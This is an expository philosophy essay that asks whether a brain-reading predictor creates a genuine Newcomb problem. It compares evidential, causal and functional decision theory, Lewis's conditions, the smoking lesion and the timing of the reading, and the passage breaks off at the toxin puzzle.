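# Is a brain-reading predictor a Newcomb predictor? How to judge a case, and whether the causal route matters

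## Newcomb's problem and the theories that answer it

Newcomb's problem is a thought experiment in decision theory, the study of how a person with given beliefs and goals ought to choose. A predictor guesses which of two options you will take and sets your rewards based on that prediction before you choose. The physicist William Newcomb devised the problem. The philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969 as a case where two standard principles of rational choice support different options, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* recounts.

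Brain-reading predictors appeared early in discussions of Newcomb's problem. Writing as a guest in Gardner's 1974 column *Reflections on Newcomb's problem*, Nozick suggested that we picture the predictor as God, or as a graduate student from another planet who measures the state of our brains before predicting. In the textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, the predictor is a demon who scanned your brain last night without your knowledge. Neither story includes an account of how the predictor gets from a scan to a prediction, and the possible methods are very different. One predictor might only sort you into a personality type, while another might run a working copy of you. It is not obvious that both put you in the position Newcomb described, or that you should care which one you face.

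### The laboratory case

Suppose you can take either an opaque box alone or both that box and a transparent one containing $1,000. Before you choose, laboratory staff read your brain and predict which you will do. They put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if they expect you to take it alone, and nothing if they expect you to take both. Nobody touches the contents after that. You then choose, knowing everything about the arrangement except what the staff predicted.

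| | Staff predicted one box | Staff predicted both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| You take only the opaque box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| You take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Taking only the opaque box is one-boxing, and taking both is two-boxing. A predictor is whoever or whatever fills the opaque box according to what it expects the chooser to take. The laboratory is a reader, which is a predictor that gets its information by measuring, inspecting or simulating the chooser's brain or program.

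The laboratory's accuracy, R, is 0.9. *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* (Neal 2026) defines R as the probability that the prediction is correct given the choice you actually make, with the same value for both choices. Of every 100 people who one-box, about 90 find the million, and of every 100 who two-box, about 90 find the opaque box empty. An overall success rate would not be enough, because if 99 visitors in 100 took both boxes, staff who left the opaque box empty for everybody would be right 99 percent of the time but wrong about every one-boxer.

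Assume too that you care only about the money and that each extra dollar is worth as much to you as the last. The payoffs stay the same in every later variant of the case, and only the brain reader's method and timing change.

### The argument for one box

The staff have probably foreseen your choice, so you will probably get the million if you take only the opaque box and $1,000 if you take both. Evidential decision theory (EDT) generalizes this reasoning. Under EDT, you choose the act that would be the best news about how things will turn out, and you compare acts by weighting each possible payoff by its probability given the act.

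Value of one-boxing = 0.9 × $1,000,000 + 0.1 × $0 = $900,000

Value of two-boxing = 0.1 × $1,001,000 + 0.9 × $1,000 = $101,000

The accuracy could be a great deal worse without changing the advice. For a general R, one-boxing has the higher value when

R × 1,000,000 > (1 − R) × 1,001,000 + R × 1,000

The right-hand side simplifies to 1,001,000 − 1,000,000R, so the condition is 2,000,000R > 1,001,000, or R > 0.5005. One-boxing therefore has the higher expected value even if the predictor is only slightly more accurate than a coin toss. The threshold is this low because the hidden prize is a thousand times the visible one. With a ratio of ten to one, Neal notes, R would have to exceed 0.55. Many of the people who wrote to Gardner's magazine about the problem did this calculation, got 0.5005 and thought no puzzle remained.

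Philosophers call a blunter argument for one-boxing "Why ain'cha rich?" Most one-boxers leave with a million dollars and most two-boxers with a thousand. Your only goal is to get money, and you have been told nothing that makes you an exception.

### The argument for both boxes

By the time you choose, the staff have either put the million in or left it out. If it is there, two-boxing gets you $1,001,000 instead of $1,000,000. If it isn't, two-boxing gets you $1,000 instead of nothing. Two-boxing dominates one-boxing because it leaves you $1,000 better off in either state of the world.

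*Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* adds a friend to Newcomb's problem. She helped prepare the boxes, knows what is in the opaque one, and has agreed to signal which choice would be better for you. She will signal "both" whether the opaque box is empty or full. You already know her advice, so you could follow it without looking at her, and arguably you should follow it even if she doesn't exist.

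Dominance arguments do sometimes go wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a student who reasons that he will either pass his exam or fail it, that studying is wasted effort in both cases, and that he should therefore not study. He wrongly treats passing and failing as unrelated to studying. The two-boxer may be making the same mistake, since the contents of the box match the choice nine times in ten. *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory* (Schmidtz and Wright 2008) redraws the table so that dominance disappears. If the columns are "the staff are right" and "the staff are wrong", one-boxing pays $1,000,000 or $0 and two-boxing pays $1,000 or $1,001,000, so neither choice is better in both columns. The two tables describe the same situation, so we need a reason other than the payoffs to use one rather than the other.

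Nozick held that a dominance argument fails when the act influences the state, as studying influences passing, but not when the two are only statistically linked. He rejected the proposal that dominance is safe only where the states are probabilistically independent of the acts, which would rule out using it in Newcomb's problem. His example, which he repeated in Gardner's column, is a man who knows that one of two men is his father. One of the two died young of an inherited disease, and the gene for it also inclines its carriers towards scholarship. The son would somewhat prefer an academic career to professional baseball, but he picks baseball because an academic career would be a sign that he has the gene. Nozick called this reasoning "perfectly wild", since the career is evidence about who the father was but has no influence on it.

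Causal decision theory (CDT) recommends the act whose effects are best in expectation. An early formula for it appears in *Letter to David Lewis* (1980), which Robert Stalnaker wrote in 1972 after reading Nozick's paper. Stalnaker replaced the probability of a state given the act, which evidential theorists use, with the probability that the state would obtain if you performed the act. The laboratory staff filled the box or left it empty before you chose, so the probability that it would be full if you took one box, p, is also the probability that it would be full if you took both.

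Expected payoff of one-boxing = p × $1,000,000

Expected payoff of two-boxing = p × $1,001,000 + (1 − p) × $1,000 = p × $1,000,000 + $1,000

The difference is $1,000 for every value of p and does not depend on R. A causal decision theorist therefore takes both boxes whether R is 0.6, 0.9 or 0.9999. She may well expect to do badly. If R = 0.9 and she is confident that she will two-box, she should set p near 0.1, which gives expected values of about $100,000 for one-boxing and $101,000 for two-boxing. Stalnaker accepted this consequence. He wrote that after taking both boxes, you should bet that you have missed the million, but you still have no reason to wish you had chosen differently, because a different choice would have changed the fair betting odds but not the facts.

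All of this depends on the contents being causally independent of the choice. If the staff could empty the box through a trapdoor after watching you reach for the second one, p would differ between the two acts and a causal decision theorist would one-box as well. Schmidtz and Wright would take both boxes if they knew that their choice had no causal bearing on the contents, and only one if they could not rule it out. If q is your probability that your choice influences the contents strongly enough to produce the 90 percent accuracy, then one-boxing is worth $799,000 more with probability q and $1,000 less with probability 1 − q, so it is the better choice once q exceeds 1 in 800. The laboratory case stipulates that q is zero, but somebody facing a real machine whose workings they do not fully understand would find it hard to be that certain.

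Two-boxers usually explain why one-boxers end up richer by saying that the situation rewards irrational people. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* compares one-boxers with business-class passengers, who are on average richer than economy passengers, though buying an expensive ticket will not make you rich. A one-boxer who leaves with $1,000,000 had $1,001,000 in front of her and left $1,000 behind. This answers the charge that two-boxers have overlooked something, but it is unlikely to persuade a one-boxer, who thinks that you join one group or the other by choosing.

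Opinion has stayed divided. Of the first 148 letters to Gardner's magazine that tried to resolve the problem, 89 favoured one box, 37 favoured both, and most of the rest held that the conditions were impossible or inconsistent. By contrast, in a 2020 survey of philosophers, 39 percent chose both boxes and 31 percent chose one.

### The smoking lesion

Two-boxers often appeal to a medical case in which their way of reasoning seems plainly right. In this case, contrary to fact, smoking does not cause lung cancer. Some people have a lesion that inclines them to smoke and also tends to give them cancer, so smokers get cancer far more often than non-smokers even though smoking does them no harm. Susan enjoys smoking, cannot tell whether she has the lesion, and is deciding whether to smoke. The case derives from the statistician R. A. Fisher's suggestion that a gene might explain the link between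 smoking and cancer. Tobacco companies promoted an explanation of this kind.

The lesion is a common cause, meaning it influences two later things that do not influence each other. Statisticians call this pattern confounding, as Sjölander (2026) points out in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*.

The smoking lesion problem can have the same payoffs as the laboratory case. In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) value the pleasure of smoking at $1,000 and escaping death from cancer at $1,000,000. Suppose 90 percent of people who abstain stay healthy, but only 10 percent of those who smoke do. The evidential expected values are then the same as for the boxes, $900,000 for abstaining and $101,000 for smoking, so Susan gives up cigarettes if she applies EDT straightforwardly. A causal decision theorist smokes, because smoking is worth $1,000 more whether or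 not she has the lesion.

Nearly everyone who considers the case thinks Susan should smoke, and Neal knows of no dissent. She either has the lesion or doesn't, and abstaining won't remove it. If researchers randomly assigned people to smoke or abstain, they would find the same cancer rate in both groups. Abstaining would improve the forecast of Susan's health without improving her health, and she would have given up smoking for nothing. Stalnaker had this sort of case in mind when he wrote that "only an ostrich would count this as any sort of reason" to act. If Susan smokes, falls ill, and is asked why she is dying if she chose so well, she can rightly answer that she had the lesion all along.

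Defenders of EDT mostly agree that Susan should smoke, and argue that their theory permits it. On the "tickle defence", the lesion works by giving her a craving. Once she notices the craving, she already has evidence of the lesion, and lighting the cigarette adds none. Neal suspects that people first judge the case by an intuitive sense of cause and effect, then look for an explanation that leaves causation out. That seems plausible as psychology, but it does not refute the defence, which would still work for any common cause whose influence the chooser can detect in herself before acting.

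Many two-boxers think this verdict carries over to the boxes, because in both cases some earlier state of affairs settles whether you get the large prize, and you then decide about a small one. Nozick also favored taking both boxes, but he warned in Gardner's column that an easy case with the same structure doesn't by itself settle a hard one, because whatever makes the hard case hard might also be a reason to decide it differently.

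### A third theory, and two questions about brain readers

Yudkowsky and Soares think there is such a reason. Under their functional decision theory (FDT), you choose as if you were setting the output of your decision procedure in everything that runs or models it, including a predictor. An FDT agent one-boxes when the predictor has an accurate model of her reasoning, but smokes in the lesion case because a lesion contains no model of anyone's reasoning.

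A laboratory that reads brains could fall on either side of that line, which raises two questions. The first is whether the reading ties the prediction to your choice in the way Newcomb's predictor does, or only in the way the lesion is tied to smoking. Accuracy alone can't settle this, because staff who had found a physical marker that happens to be common among one-boxers might reach R = 0.9 without representing any of your reasoning, and staff who simulated your whole deliberation might do no better. The second is whether the causal route (the chain of events connecting your decision-making with what the reader does) should affect what you take, if the contents of the box match your choice nine times in ten. For an evidential decision theorist, the route matters only through its effect on the probabilities once she has taken account of everything she knows about herself. A causal decision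 theorist needs to know whether her choice has any influence on the contents, and a functional decision theorist needs to know whether the reader has modelled the procedure by which she is now deciding.

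## What a case must contain to count as a Newcomb problem

Newcomb's story has a mysterious predictor, a sealed box and a prediction made in advance. A brain-reading experiment might lack any of these, so to judge whether it is the same problem, we need to know which of them affect the decision. In *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, the philosopher David Lewis (1979) removed them one at a time to see what remained of the problem.

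### Lewis's reduction

Lewis starts from three conditions:

1. You can take $1,000 or leave it.
2. You may also get $1,000,000, but nothing you do now has any effect on whether you get it.
3. You get the million if and only if somebody predicts that you will leave the thousand.

He keeps the first two and weakens the third. The prediction doesn't have to come before the choice, since we credit new theories with "predicting" facts that scientists had already observed. The second condition is what matters, and predicting early is just one good way to satisfy it. Suppose the laboratory records your brain activity on Monday, you choose in a sealed room on Tuesday, and the staff don't analyse the recording until Wednesday, when they decide whether to pay you the million. If nobody has told them what you took, your choice had no effect on their decision, and your position on Tuesday was the same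 as if they had filled the box on Monday night.

Nobody has to make a prediction either. A scanner could trigger a machine that fills the box, or staff could fill it whenever the scanner gives a certain result, without knowing that the result has anything to do with your choice. The third condition then requires only that the million depend on the outcome of a "potentially predictive process". You get the million if and only if the process has an outcome from which somebody could justifiably predict that you will leave the thousand. The process can run before, during or after your choice.

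The process can also be quite unreliable. Let *a* be the probability that it is right about you if you two-box, and *b* the probability that it is right if you one-box. Under EDT, one-boxing is worth *b* × $1,000,000 and two-boxing is worth (1 − *a*) × $1,000,000 + $1,000. One-boxing is better when *a* + *b* > 1.001, so the average of the two accuracies has to exceed 0.5005, the same threshold as before, but the accuracies no longer have to be equal. Suppose the process is right about 60 percent of one-boxers and 45 percent of two-boxers, an average of 0.525. Under EDT, one-boxing is then worth $600,000 and two-boxing $551,000. So the two theories can recommend different choices even when the process is wrong about most two-boxers.

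Below the threshold, EDT and CDT both recommend taking both boxes. Lewis thought we could still call this a version of Newcomb's problem, because it meets the three conditions. José Luis Bermúdez, a philosopher who doubts that real Newcomb problems exist, requires the theories to disagree. The stricter usage is more helpful to someone who has to act, because the label makes no difference to her when every theory gives the same advice.

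Lewis's three conditions cover the smoking lesion, at least if we simplify the case so that the lesion alone determines who gets cancer. Susan can take or leave the pleasure of smoking, nothing she does now affects whether she has the lesion, and a doctor who found it could justifiably predict that she will smoke. The conditions therefore don't distinguish the lesion from a predictor that models your reasoning, whereas FDT does.

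### Replicas and prisoners

Lewis's favourite example of a potentially predictive process is simulation. Somebody makes a replica of you, puts it in a replica of your situation, and sees whether it takes its thousand. Even if nobody watches, the replica's choice could justify a prediction about yours, so the third condition can become "you get the million if and only if your replica leaves its thousand". The replica might be an atom-for-atom duplicate, a working scale model, a pattern of bits in a computer or beads on an abacus. It can also be a poor copy, because the threshold is so low.

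The easiest replica to find is another person in your position. Suppose you and another visitor are in separate rooms. Each of you can take $1,000, and each gets $1,000,000 if and only if the other leaves the thousand. If you both take it, you get $1,000 each, and if you both leave it, you get $1,000,000 each. If only you take it, you get $1,001,000 and the other visitor gets nothing. This is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by choosing selfishly whatever the other does, but both do worse if both choose selfishly than if neither does. Your payoffs are the same as in the laboratory case, with the other visitor's choice in place of the staff's prediction. Lewis concluded that a prisoner's dilemma is two Newcomb problems side by side.

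The similarity is easiest to see in the twin prisoner's dilemma, which Nozick had already described. The players are so alike that each expects the other to choose as she does. Lewis would take the thousand even if the other player were his perfect twin, because his choice has no effect on the twin's, but an evidential decision theorist would leave the thousand.

Bermúdez objected to this last step in 2013, and Badici sets out and rejects his argument in *Prisoner's Dilemma and Newcomb's Problem* (2023). According to Bermúdez, the dilemma is a Newcomb problem only if the players know they are similar enough to serve as simulations of each other. But players who know this can't take seriously the two outcomes in which they choose differently, and a prisoner's dilemma needs all four outcomes to be live possibilities. Badici replies that Lewis never assumed such confidence. If you think there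 is a 60 percent chance that the other visitor will choose as you do, all four outcomes are live, and EDT still favors leaving the thousand, with an expected value of $600,000 against $401,000 for taking it. Céspedes also sides with Lewis in *There are replicas and replicas* (2013).

I think the reply works for players who are moderately alike. Bermúdez's argument is stronger for near-perfect twins, but then he is objecting to the name "prisoner's dilemma", and each twin's situation still meets Lewis's three conditions.

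Bermúdez also objects that the two problems belong to different theories. Game theory deals with players who have preferences and whose best choices depend on one another, whereas a predictor only responds to what it expects you to do and has no preference among the outcomes. Badici answers that a predictor can at least prefer true predictions to false ones. A scanner wired to a box-filling machine wouldn't have even that preference. But Lewis's claim is about the position of one chooser at a time, and your position is the same whether or not whatever determines if you get the million has preferences.

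Woodward (2006) points out in *Why Prisoners' Dilemma is Not a Newcomb Problem* that real-life prisoner's dilemmas, such as trade disputes, are usually repeated, often with the same partner. What you do today can then affect what your partner does next time, so Lewis's second condition fails for the later rounds. This weakens Lewis's remark that Newcomb problems are common in ordinary life, but it doesn't affect his argument about one-off dilemmas.

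The philosopher J. Howard Sobel makes a point, which Badici accepts, that is more useful for judging brain readers. You might be nearly sure that another person will do the same as you without her choice being evidence about yours. Suppose you are 99 percent sure that you will take the thousand and, on separate grounds, 99 percent sure that she will take hers. The probability that you match is then 0.99 × 0.99 + 0.01 × 0.01, or about 98 percent. But her choice would match yours with probability 0.99 if you took the thousand and only 0.01 if you left it. The average of these two accuracies is exactly 0.5, so the theories don't disagree. Badici thinks a good replica must reason as you do, and that a matching result isn't enough.

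### What you may know while deliberating

Lewis says little about what the chooser knows. Two later lists of conditions are more detailed. In 2018 the decision theorist James Joyce gave five conditions for a valid Newcomb problem. The first two concern a predictor that examines your brain state, so Joyce's standard predictor is already a brain reader. Neal, whose list has thirteen conditions, thinks this restricts the predictor too much, and adds that examining a brain state is not enough for highly reliable prediction. Joyce's other three conditions cover how the boxes are filled, how accurate the predictor is and whether you are free to change your mind. Neal's list has corresponding conditions, but Joyce lets the accuracy differ between one-boxers and two-boxers.

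Several of Neal's conditions preserve the causal independence that Lewis required. The predictor is part of the physical world and can't see the future. It examines you without changing how you think, and nobody can alter the boxes once they are filled. You then have ample time to deliberate and can change your mind. Neal requires this time because any thinking you do before the boxes are filled might influence the prediction. A device that detects a finished decision a moment before you act would leave no time for this deliberation.

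Other conditions concern the participants. Some must choose each way, and at least some must be inclined to think carefully. Neal doesn't require everyone to be perfectly rational, because perfectly rational people would all make the same choice, and predicting it would take no skill. Each person plays once and cares only about her own money, so nobody one-boxes to build a reputation.

Neal's most demanding condition is that nothing you know while deliberating should change your estimate of the predictor's accuracy, given either choice. If R is 0.9, you should still think there is a 90 percent chance that the staff are right if you one-box, and the same chance if you two-box, after taking into account your age, your education, the laboratory's method and any inclination you already feel. Without this condition you couldn't use R in the evidential calculation, because R describes visitors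 in general and EDT requires the probabilities that apply to you.

Neal uses a story by Viger, Hoefer and Viger (2019), who favour one-boxing, to show how a case can fail this test. In a game show, an oracle called Cassandra interviews the contestants and predicts their choices with 99 percent accuracy. The first contestant, a single parent of three, takes one box and wins the million. Cassandra asks the second only whether she is a graduate student in philosophy. She is, and she takes both boxes and finds the opaque one empty.

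Neal points out that the student could have worked out that her box was empty, although the story seems meant to mock two-boxers. She knows that nearly all philosophy students take both boxes and that Cassandra had no other evidence. If she is 99 percent sure that the box is empty whatever she does, then on EDT one-boxing is worth $10,000 and two-boxing is worth $11,000, so she should take both boxes on either theory. Cassandra's predictions are 99 percent accurate overall, but that figure doesn't apply to this student if she one-boxes.

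Suppose instead that the student has only just started her degree and doesn't know what other philosophy students think about the problem. If she considers herself typical, her own choice is evidence of what most of them choose, and so of what Cassandra predicted. But if she used to be a military intelligence officer, she may decide that Cassandra's record with philosophy students is little evidence about someone with her background, and the condition fails again. The condition is easier to satisfy when the predictor is very accurate. If R is 0.9, you can easily imagine being in the tenth of people whom the staff misread, but it is harder to believe you are an exception if R is 0.9999.

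Choosing at random can break the condition too. Suppose half the visitors to a laboratory use a device that gives them an 80 percent chance of one-boxing, and the other half use one that gives them a 20 percent chance. The staff know which group each visitor is in but can't foresee what a device will do, so they predict one-boxing for the first group and two-boxing for the second. Their predictions are correct for 80 percent of one-boxers and 80 percent of two-boxers. But if you know you are in the first group, you can infer that your box is full, so you know the staff will be right if you one-box and wrong if you don't. Nozick avoided this by stipulating that the predictor leaves the box empty for anyone it expects to randomize. Neal finds this restriction odd, though he accepts that people facing the standard problem have no reason to randomize.

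The tickle defence of the smoker is the same kind of argument, because it relies on Susan's knowledge of her own craving. Bermúdez, as summarized by the blogger thiagovscoelho, argues that people in supposed real-life Newcomb problems always have such knowledge, because they can't work out what the theories recommend without knowing their own preferences and beliefs. That seems too strong. You might know exactly how much you want $1,000 and still have no idea what you will choose in a puzzle that has divided philosophers for decades.

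### Whether any predictor could meet the conditions

Mackie (1977), in *Newcomb's Paradox and the Direction of Causation*, asked how a predictor could have achieved an excellent record. In some of his explanations, the choice affects the prize. The predictor might have a trapdoor for removing the money, the choice might affect the earlier filling of the box through backward causation, or the game might be repeated so that the predictor learns from your last move. Even a causal theorist would accept that one-boxing is sensible in these cases.

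In other explanations you have no real choice. The predictor might be a hypnotist who makes people choose in line with what is already in the box, or a psychologist with an infallible theory of your character. Mackie thought it pointless to ask what you should do if your character has already fixed what you will do. If you can still shape your character before the psychologist examines you, you should make yourself a one-boxer. If the psychologist can be fooled, you should do better still by seeming to be a one-boxer, perhaps sincerely intending to one-box, and then changing your mind at the last minute.

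The remaining possibilities are that the predictor has been lucky, or uses hypnosis or psychology that people can occasionally defeat. Mackie would take both boxes in these cases. He concluded that no conceivable situation meets the whole natural specification, and that the paradoxical case "simply cannot occur".

This conclusion depends on how accurate the predictor must be. An open choice and causal independence are hard to combine with near-perfect prediction, but much easier to combine with an accuracy of 0.9, or even 0.6. Mackie's fallible psychologist could reach that accuracy while leaving your choice open. EDT and CDT would then disagree, which is all that the stricter definition requires. Bermúdez has challenged anyone who disagrees with him to describe a case in full and explain why the chooser should believe the probabilities. Neal accepts the challenge and describes moderately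 accurate predictors that use present-day technology.

*Newcomb's Paradox Realized with Backward Causation* (Schmidt 1998) tries to meet the demand for a perfect predictor. Its story is set in a universe with classical, deterministic physics. The predictors are "dwarfs", many orders of magnitude smaller than the particles in our bodies, who measure those particles so precisely that they can calculate human behaviour up to 24 hours ahead, much as astronomers calculate the motion of planets. One morning you find a cheque for £1,000 on your kitchen table and a note giving you one minute to take or leave it. A day before the end of that minute, the dwarfs had calculated what you would do and written either £1,000,000 or £0 on a second cheque, too small for any human instrument to detect.

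An infallible prediction could lead to a contradiction if you learned of it and then did the opposite. The dwarfs are too weak to warn you in time. They can affect objects on our scale only by nudging particles and waiting 24 hours and one minute for the effects to grow, so any message about what they had written would arrive a minute too late.

Schmidt's dwarfs are brain readers in the fullest sense, since they measure everything in your body, and the example shows that perfect prediction doesn't require magic. But one minute is little time to deliberate. Neal remarks that if Schmidt's argument really needed such a short limit, it would refute itself, because the paper took much longer than a minute to write. Neal also doubts that anyone could be completely certain of facing a perfect predictor.

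### Whether your choice could count as a cause

Schmidt doesn't think the dwarfs' game satisfies Lewis's second condition. He argues that, for ordinary human purposes, leaving the £1,000 causes the dwarfs to have written the million. The player leaves the £1,000 so that the dwarfs will have written the million, and a means to an end is normally one of its causes. He also imagines a crueller game in which tiny robots kill a dwarf whenever they predict that the player will take the £1,000. Schmidt expects that a court would convict a player who knew this and took the money anyway.

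He admits that some evidence points the other way. Nothing travels from the choice back to the cheque, and an earlier arrangement of particles caused both. He replies to the second point that in a deterministic universe any two events have a common cause in some earlier state of the world, so a common cause can't by itself show that one didn't cause the other. He is right about that, but when you strike a match, a process also leads from the strike to the flame, and no such process leads from your choice to the dwarfs' pen. A defence lawyer might add that the dwarf had been dead for a day and that refusing the money would not have saved her.

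The philosopher Huw Price defends a more general version of the idea. "Causes are just means to ends", he told Edmonds (2025), in *Thought experiment 14*. He wants the predictor to have put the million in the box, and one-boxing is a means to that end, so he counts it as a cause. Edmonds, a long-standing two-boxer, changed his mind after talking to Price, partly because he came to think quantum mechanics at least permits backward causation.

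Price's argument doesn't depend on quantum mechanics. In *"Click!" Bait for Causalists*, Price and Liu (2018) base it on an example by the philosopher Michael Dummett. In his example, whenever you say "Click!" before opening an envelope, it turns out not to contain a bill. This goes on for months, and you can find no ordinary explanation. Dummett thought it would be rational to keep saying "Click!", even though the sender sealed the envelope the day before. Price and Liu turn this into a Newcomb problem by charging you two pence for each "Click!". Saying nothing saves you two pence whatever is in the envelope, but you get fewer bills when you say "Click!".

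They then ask causal decision theorists how they know that saying "Click!" doesn't cause the absence of a bill. If the theorists answer that causes never come after their effects, they have to explain why a rule about timing should govern what it is rational to do. If they answer that causes are whatever it is rational to use as means, they can't appeal to causation to settle a dispute about what is rational.

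This doesn't commit Price and Liu to giving up cigarettes in the lesion case, because they ask whether people who act for the sake of the prize get it more often. People who one-box to get the million do get it more often, at least in the standard problem, but people who abstain to avoid cancer don't avoid it more often. The same test would help with a brain reader whose method is obscure, because we can apply it without agreeing on what causation is.

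A causal decision theorist can reply that a real cause has its effect however the act comes about. A drug that cures people still cures them if a coin toss decides who takes it. But if a coin toss that the staff couldn't foresee decided what each visitor took, one-boxers would find the million no more often than two-boxers. I think this is a good reason to keep calling the contents causally independent of the choice. It doesn't fully answer Price and Liu, who would ask why a coin tosser's results should guide you when you are choosing for reasons.

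Wolpert and Benford (2010), in *What does Newcomb's paradox teach us?*, use probabilities and leave out causation. They argue that one-boxers and two-boxers play different games. In the one-boxer's game, the predictor fixes how likely it is to be right given each choice, and you set the probability of each choice. In the two-boxer's game, the predictor fixes the probability of each prediction, and you choose independently of what it predicted.

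You can't play both games at once. Suppose the staff are right 90 percent of the time whichever option you take, and you one-box with probability 0.5. Then you one-box in 90 percent of the cases where they predicted it and in 10 percent of the cases where they didn't, so your choice isn't independent of the prediction. If you make your choice independent by tossing a coin they can't foresee, they are right only half the time. Wolpert and Benford conclude that Newcomb's question has no answer until somebody specifies which game you are playing. Neal objects that the two-boxer's game discards the predictor's skill, which is the defining feature of the problem. A two-boxer can accept that her choice and the prediction are statistically linked, and deny only that one affects the other.

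Wolpert and Benford also claim that the order of events makes no difference. Their equations contain no time variable, so the "prediction" could come after the choice, and the algorithm could even observe the choice directly. Lewis agrees, but only if the choice has no effect on the outcome. That condition holds if staff analyse Monday's recording on Wednesday, but not if they watch you choose and then fill the box. In the second case, a causal decision theorist would take one box. The two arrangements can produce the same probabilities, so a theory that contains only probabilities can't distinguish them.

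### A checklist

To judge a particular reader, ask the following questions.

1. **Payoffs.** Would taking the extra $1,000 leave you better off whatever the reader has already done?
2. **Independence.** Is the large prize beyond the influence of anything you do or think from now on?
3. **Open choice.** Do you still have the time and freedom to change your mind after the reading?
4. **Accuracy.** Is the reader's accuracy, averaged over the two choices, above 0.5005?
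5. **Your own knowledge.** Does the average stay above 0.5005 once you take into account everything you know about yourself, the reader's method and your deliberation so far?
6. **Route.** Does the reader track a trait, a model of your reasoning or a running copy of you, and do people who one-box for the sake of the million get it more often?

If the answer to the first five is yes, EDT recommends one box and CDT recommends both. FDT's advice depends on the sixth.

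## When the reading happens, and whether you can still change your mind

A brain-reading predictor might work in either of two ways. It might detect a decision you have already made, just before your hand carries it out, or it might measure your brain while you are still undecided, to predict what you will probably decide. Either method could match the contents of the box to your choice nine times in ten. But a causal decision theorist would take one box if the device detects the finished decision, and both boxes if it measures the earlier state.

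### Two causal diagrams

Suppose you make up your mind, the laboratory's scanner detects the decision, and a machine fills the box or leaves it empty before your hand moves. In a causal diagram, an arrow from one event to another means that the first influences the second. Here, one arrow runs from your decision to the reading, and another from the reading to the contents of the box. This is output reading, which means detecting a decision already made, before or while the person carries it out.

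Now suppose the scanner records your brain an hour before you decide. An arrow runs from your brain state at that time to the reading, and from there to the box. Another runs from the same brain state to your decision. No arrow runs from the decision to the reading. The early brain state is a common cause of the reading and the decision, as the lesion is of smoking and cancer.

Under output reading, CDT and EDT both give $900,000 for deciding on one box and $101,000 for deciding on both, because the 0.9 here measures both how well the decision predicts the contents and how strongly it influences them. FDT also recommends one box. The case fails Lewis's condition that nothing you do now affects whether you get the million, so it is not a Newcomb problem. It has the same structure as a vending machine that misreads one button press in ten.

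If the scanner recorded your brain an hour before you decide, your decision does not affect what is in the boxes, so CDT recommends taking both boxes, while EDT recommends taking one. FDT's recommendation depends on whether the scanner recorded anything that represents your reasoning.

Engineers at the University of Tokyo have built a robot hand that wins at rock-paper-scissors by output reading. A high-speed camera watches the human player's hand begin to form a shape, and the robot forms the winning shape within milliseconds. The robot is responding to a move already under way, though spectators may think it has predicted the move. If such a robot filled the opaque box in Newcomb's problem, players would quickly learn to reach for one box.

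As Lewis argued, the order of events matters only because it usually determines what can influence what. Spohn (2012) agrees in *Reversing 30 years of discussion*, and adds that nobody would dispute one-boxing if the act influenced the prediction.

An observer may be unable to tell the two arrangements apart. In *Newcomb University*, a short play by Elga (2020), electrical outlets scan the brain of anyone who approaches and choose a program before the person decides whether to touch them. If an outlet predicts a touch, it shocks a person who touches it and gives a worse shock to a person who doesn't. If it predicts no touch, it gives no shocks and plays a pleasant melody when touched. Touching is better under either program, so Professor Causey, a causal decision theorist, touches every outlet he passes and gets a shock every time. Everyone else walks past unharmed. When Causey learns that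 the outlets one floor up are ordinary, he stops touching those, although touching has hurt him equally on both floors.

Elga suspects that Causey looks foolish partly because we can't help wondering whether his outlets are ordinary too. If he were suspicious enough, CDT would also tell him not to touch them. Weber (2016), in *A Robust Resolution of Newcomb's Paradox*, builds this kind of doubt into the problem by giving the chooser a probability of moving first. One-boxing is best once that probability passes a threshold, which is again 1 in 800 with the laboratory's payoffs and accuracy.

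The staff could find out which kind of scanner they have by asking visitors to choose by coin toss at the last moment. A scanner that reads outputs would still be right 90 percent of the time, but one that records the brain an hour before the toss would be right only half the time.

### When you can still reverse the decision

Output reading is simple only if nothing can happen between the reading and the act. Suppose the scanner detects your intention at noon, the staff immediately fill the box or leave it empty, and you don't take your boxes until one o'clock. You then have an hour to change your mind. Spohn complains that most of the literature blurs the difference between deciding and acting. The difference matters here because your intention at noon influences the contents of the box, but your act at one o'clock does not.

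If the scanner identifies your noon intention correctly with probability 0.9, the possible combinations have these expected values.

| | You then take one box | You then take both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| At noon you intend to take one box | $900,000 | $901,000 |
| At noon you intend to take both boxes | $100,000 | $101,000 |

Before noon, CDT recommends intending to take one box, which is worth $800,000 more whatever you do later. After noon, it recommends taking both, which is worth $1,000 more whatever you intended, so the best combination is to intend to take one box and then take both.

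EDT may give the same advice after noon. If you remember that you intended to take one box, and the scanner picked up nothing else, you should be 90 percent sure that the box is full whether or not you change your mind. Your final choice gives you no further evidence about the contents, so taking both boxes also has the higher evidential value. The case fails the checklist question about your own knowledge.

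EDT's advice can change if the scanner also picked up how firm your intention was. Reversing would then be some evidence that the staff saw you wavering and left the box empty. EDT recommends sticking with one box if reversing would lower your probability that the box is full by more than 0.001, because a 0.001 chance of $1,000,000 is worth as much as the visible $1,000. CDT still recommends reversing, so in that case the two theories disagree and you have a Newcomb problem.

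It therefore matters whether the laboratory measured its accuracy against people's intentions or against what they finally took. Suppose 100 visitors intend to take one box at noon, 100 intend to take both, and half of the first hundred then switch to both. The scanner reads 90 percent of the intentions correctly in each group. Of the 50 people who finally take one box, 45 find it full, so the staff were right about 90 percent of them. Of the 150 who take both, the staff predicted two-boxing for 95, or about 63 percent. The average of the two accuracies is still far above 0.5005, and an outsider who didn't know the intentions would think that one-boxing was strongly linked to the million. But each person who switched remembers what she intended at noon, so she knows that her switch is no further evidence about whether the box is full.

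### The toxin puzzle

It is hard to see how anyone could plan to take both boxes after intending at noon to take only one. Kavka's *The Toxin Puzzle* (1983) raises the same difficulty. A billionaire offers you a million dollars if, at midnight, you intend to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin would make you painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. A brain scanner that you trust completely will check your intention at midnight. If you have the intention, the money will be in your account by ten in the morning, and you are free to change your mind and not drink the toxin.

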